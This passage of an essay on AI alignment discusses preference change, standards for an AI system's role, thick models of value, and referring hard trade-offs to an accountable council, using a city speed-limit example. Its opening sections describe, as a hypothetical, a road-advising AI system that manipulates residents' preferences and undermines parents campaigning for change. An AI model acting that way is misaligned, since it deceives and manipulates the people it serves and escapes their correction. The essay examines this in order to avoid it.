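Scoring by the initial preferences is the only rule in the table that never favours the campaign, but it can give the system a reason to stop people from changing their minds. Suppose the residents start out resigned to road deaths, and a group of parents then begins to persuade them otherwise. By the residents' initial standard, the lower limits count as a loss of 14.5 million hours a year, and the present ones as a loss of only six million. The system would keep the present limits however many people the parents convinced, and if their success might lead the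 council to lower the limits, the system would have a reason to undermine the parents. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking residents again every year might not help, because people whom the system had kept resigned would say they wanted no change.

A system that uses the initial preferences may still interfere with them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit about a young man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scores outcomes by his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

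They consider several other rules:

- The system could use the preferences that residents would have developed without it. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but not for improvements that the system itself could help with, and people's preferences can also get worse without any help from AI.
- It could avoid any policy that alters how preferences develop. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this leaves it with nothing to do. In the city, it might not even be able to publish the number of deaths.
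- It could look only one step ahead. This would stop the year-long campaign, but not clickbait, which pays off immediately and loses people's trust later. It would also stop the system from planning road improvements that take years.
- It could use one privileged set of preferences, such as those a person would have after ideal reflection. Someone then has to decide which set deserves the privilege.

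Their last proposal is to carry out a policy only if every set of preferences a person could come to have ranks it at least as high as doing nothing. The lower limits fail this test because residents would oppose them after the campaign. A redesigned junction that prevents two deaths a year and takes up 100,000 hours of residents' time passes, because residents would gain from it whichever of the two values they placed on preventing a death.

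But the test becomes harder to pass as the system becomes more persuasive. If the system could get residents to value a death at less than 50,000 hours, the junction would fail too, even if the system never used that ability, because the test includes every preference the system could produce.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight rules they compare either risk bad influence or are too cautious. They also point out that the same mathematics can describe good and bad influence. A campaign that teaches residents to care about deaths in a poor district could have the same structure as one that teaches them to ignore those deaths, and only a moral judgement would tell them apart. The council therefore can't leave the system to work out from residents' preferences alone which kinds of persuasion are legitimate. People can still influence each other acceptably without a theory of legitimate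 influence, as teachers and friends often do.

### Standards for the system's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues more generally that preferences are evidence about what people value and should not be the target of alignment. It disputes each of the four "preferentist" assumptions.

The first assumption is that people act roughly as if maximising a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a function leaves out why people prefer things. In their alternative model, a person evaluates options by several standards, such as safety and fairness, and weighs these against each other where possible before deciding. They also argue that the usual kind of reward, which adds up scores for each moment, can't easily represent commitments. If the council promised a bereaved family that it would fix a junction, fixing it keeps the promise, but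 someone looking only at the finished junction couldn't tell that a promise had been kept.

They argue against expected utility as the standard of rationality, using Thornley's point that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being open to exploitation. They add that, for many utility functions, exact maximisation is too hard for any realistic computer. Their deeper objection is that the standard doesn't determine which preferences anyone should have, so a resident who wants more cyclists to die can be as coherent as one who wants fewer to die.

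The third assumption is that aligning a system with one person means satisfying that person's preferences. Besides the problem that preferences change, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers don't really follow this assumption in practice. The people who rate a language model's responses usually judge whether the responses are helpful or harmless, rather than what they would personally like. So the training already aims at a standard for the role of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what someone wants, leaves hard choices to them, lets their values develop without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others on their behalf.

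The last assumption is that aligning a system with many people means satisfying their combined preferences. Aggregation theorems such as Harsanyi's don't settle how much weight each person's preferences should get, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also raise practical objections. If most raters don't notice what offends a minority, pooling their ratings produces a system that overlooks it too. Planning for everyone's preferences at once would be far too complex, no developer has much incentive to build an impartial planner, and whoever controlled one would have enormous power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have the affected people negotiate standards for each kind of system. Where people haven't agreed on a standard, a system could use one they would agree to.

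The city's residents might agree on three rules for a system that advises on roads. It must not try to change their views except by giving them accurate information, it must not let any group's risk rise above twice the average, and every district must have safe places to cross. The first rule forbids the campaign, the second gives the baby some protection whatever her neighbours want, and the third gives the woman by the six-lane road a safe place to cross. These are advantages over any method that starts by adding up what residents would give up.

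But both the present limits and the lower ones could satisfy all three rules, so the rules don't determine which to choose. Adding "protect life" and "respect people's time" wouldn't help without a trade-off rate between them. Wang (2026) makes this objection to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, arguing that standards for a role can conflict, which leaves gaps like those in people's preferences.

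Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when people can't agree, each can often use a system that follows their own goals, as long as it does little harm to others. This works for a personal assistant, but the residents of a street have to share one speed limit. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a single scale for ranking everything, and to accept at least minimal safety standards. Both expectations seem plausible, but a minimal standard probably wouldn't settle whether 45 deaths and ten million hours are better than 60 deaths.

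### Replies on behalf of preferences

A defender of preferences can reply as in the coin-toss case, by describing outcomes fully enough to include promises, fairness and freedom from manipulation. This answers the complaint that preferences can't represent such things, but not the complaint about hostile preferences, because preferences over fuller descriptions can include a dislike of cyclists as easily as a love of fairness.

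The defender can also ask what gives standards their authority. If residents have to agree to a standard, their preferences matter after all. If the system instead predicts what they *would* agree to, it has to infer this from the same unreliable evidence about what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that agreeing to a rule for everyone is different from wanting a result for oneself. A driver who would like to go faster may accept a limit he could justify to the baby's parents. This is a good reply if people reason that way when they negotiate. If drivers just bargain for the highest limit they can get, the standard will reflect their numbers and influence.

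Both views may be necessary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let a system learn and satisfy preferences in narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as planning a trip. The residents could similarly use standards to rule out some policies and let informed preferences decide among the rest. Premise 6 is most plausible when it is limited in this way and applied to residents who understand the options, whose preferences the system hasn't shaped, and who aren't imposing serious risks on people who have no say in the decision.

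### Richer models of value

Another response is to give the system more information than a ranking contains. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record what a value is about, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. They also criticise the common practice of writing a language model's values as plain text. An instruction to "be helpful" doesn't specify whether the model should give a student the answers to a take-home exam. If developers add instructions after each failure, nobody can predict how these will interact.

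Their best-developed example is *moral graph elicitation*, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about difficult choices. One question was how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks people what they would pay attention to when deciding what to say to her, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. The method counts these as values only if people care about them at least partly for their own sake. Asking people which advice they prefer would probably divide them, and asking for their values might produce slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice".

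In the city, a resident who starts by saying "stop the war on motorists" might turn out to care whether shift workers see their children before bedtime. Another, who starts by saying "no more road deaths", might care whether children can walk to school alone. Each could recognise the other's concern, which is unlikely if they only compare speed limits. They might also find a policy that addresses both concerns, such as low limits near schools and better bus services at night.

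However, such a model needs a criterion for what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. If the system classifies the enjoyment of driving fast as a taste, it can leave out a loss that some residents feel strongly about. If it classifies that enjoyment as a value, it still needs a way to weigh it against a death. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

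Methods that ask people to help define values can also favour those with the time and organisation to take part. Li warns that these methods might worsen existing inequalities. Residents of a district with an active association could tell the system in detail what they value about their quiet streets, while the people beside the six-lane road told it almost nothing.

### Leaving the choice to an accountable body

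The elected council could also choose the policy itself and answer to residents for its decision, using the system only to work out what each policy would cost and save.

Wang describes a 2020 study of liver transplants by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues. When a donor dies, the health system has to decide how far the liver may travel. Allowing long journeys means it can go to the sickest patient in the country, which reduces differences between regions, but long journeys can damage the organ and cost more. The study used American transplant records to simulate hundreds of policies. One of them ranks patients by how urgently they need a liver, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone sets the penalty, the rule gives a definite ranking whenever a liver becomes available.

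No such calculation determines which rule to use. For each rule, the researchers reported the number of deaths, the differences in access between regions, the distance that livers travelled and how sick the recipients were. They could discard a rule if another did better on some of these measures and no worse on the others. Choosing among the remaining rules meant trading one measure against another, and the researchers left that choice to the people responsible for transplant policy.

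The city's system could do the same. It would discard the lower limits with badly timed traffic lights, because the bad timing only adds delay. That would leave the present limits, the middle limits, the lower limits and walking pace. The system could then show the council that moving from the present limits to the middle ones adds about 333,000 hours of travel per death avoided. The figure is 1.2 million hours for moving from the middle limits to the lower ones, and 32 million for moving from the lower limits to walking pace. Whatever the council chose, residents could see roughly what trade-off it had made and vote against the council if they disagreed.

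Discarding the worst options doesn't show which of the remaining choices are hard. A walking-pace limit stays on the list because no other option has so few deaths, even though hardly anyone would want it. Wang suggests giving a system several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when they lead to different answers. For example, with weights of 500,000 and 800,000 hours per death, the system would redesign the junction, because that is better under both weights, but would refer the choice between the present and lower limits to the council. Wang hasn't tested this idea. Someone would also have to decide which weights are reasonable, and it would be better for the council to do this than the engineers.

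An accountable council can still neglect people, such as the baby, who can't vote, or the woman beside the six-lane road, who may choose not to. The system's report also affects the decision, because a council that sees only total deaths and hours won't notice that one district has most of the deaths. Letting a council choose therefore works best alongside standards that protect each group and specify what the report must include.

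The most serious practical objection is that many decisions are too fast or too numerous to refer to a person. Wang notes that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would defeat its own purpose and could be dangerous. Even when there is time to consult someone, there can be too many decisions. Suppose the city has 500 sets of traffic lights, and the system adjusts each of them every two minutes, trading off drivers' delays against pedestrians' safety. That is about 131 million decisions a year. If a person spent one minute approving each, the city would need about 1,200 full-time staff for the task.

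The liver example suggests a way round this. People have already chosen the rule, and a computer applies it whenever a liver arrives, so nobody has to debate each case. The council could likewise decide how long pedestrians may have to wait and how much delay to accept for their safety. It could then let the system run the lights, and review the results every year.

Some cases will arise that nobody foresaw when the rule was chosen. Wang considers two ways for the system to handle them. It could pick at random, which is quick and needs few resources but seems wrong when lives are at stake. Or it could revise its own objectives, as people do when they deliberate, but current systems can do this only to a very limited extent, and it could take them further from what people want. The council can at least choose a cautious default, such as having a car slow down whenever its rules conflict. But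 this also makes trips longer, and if cars do it often enough, the council will have slowed the city's traffic without voting on it.
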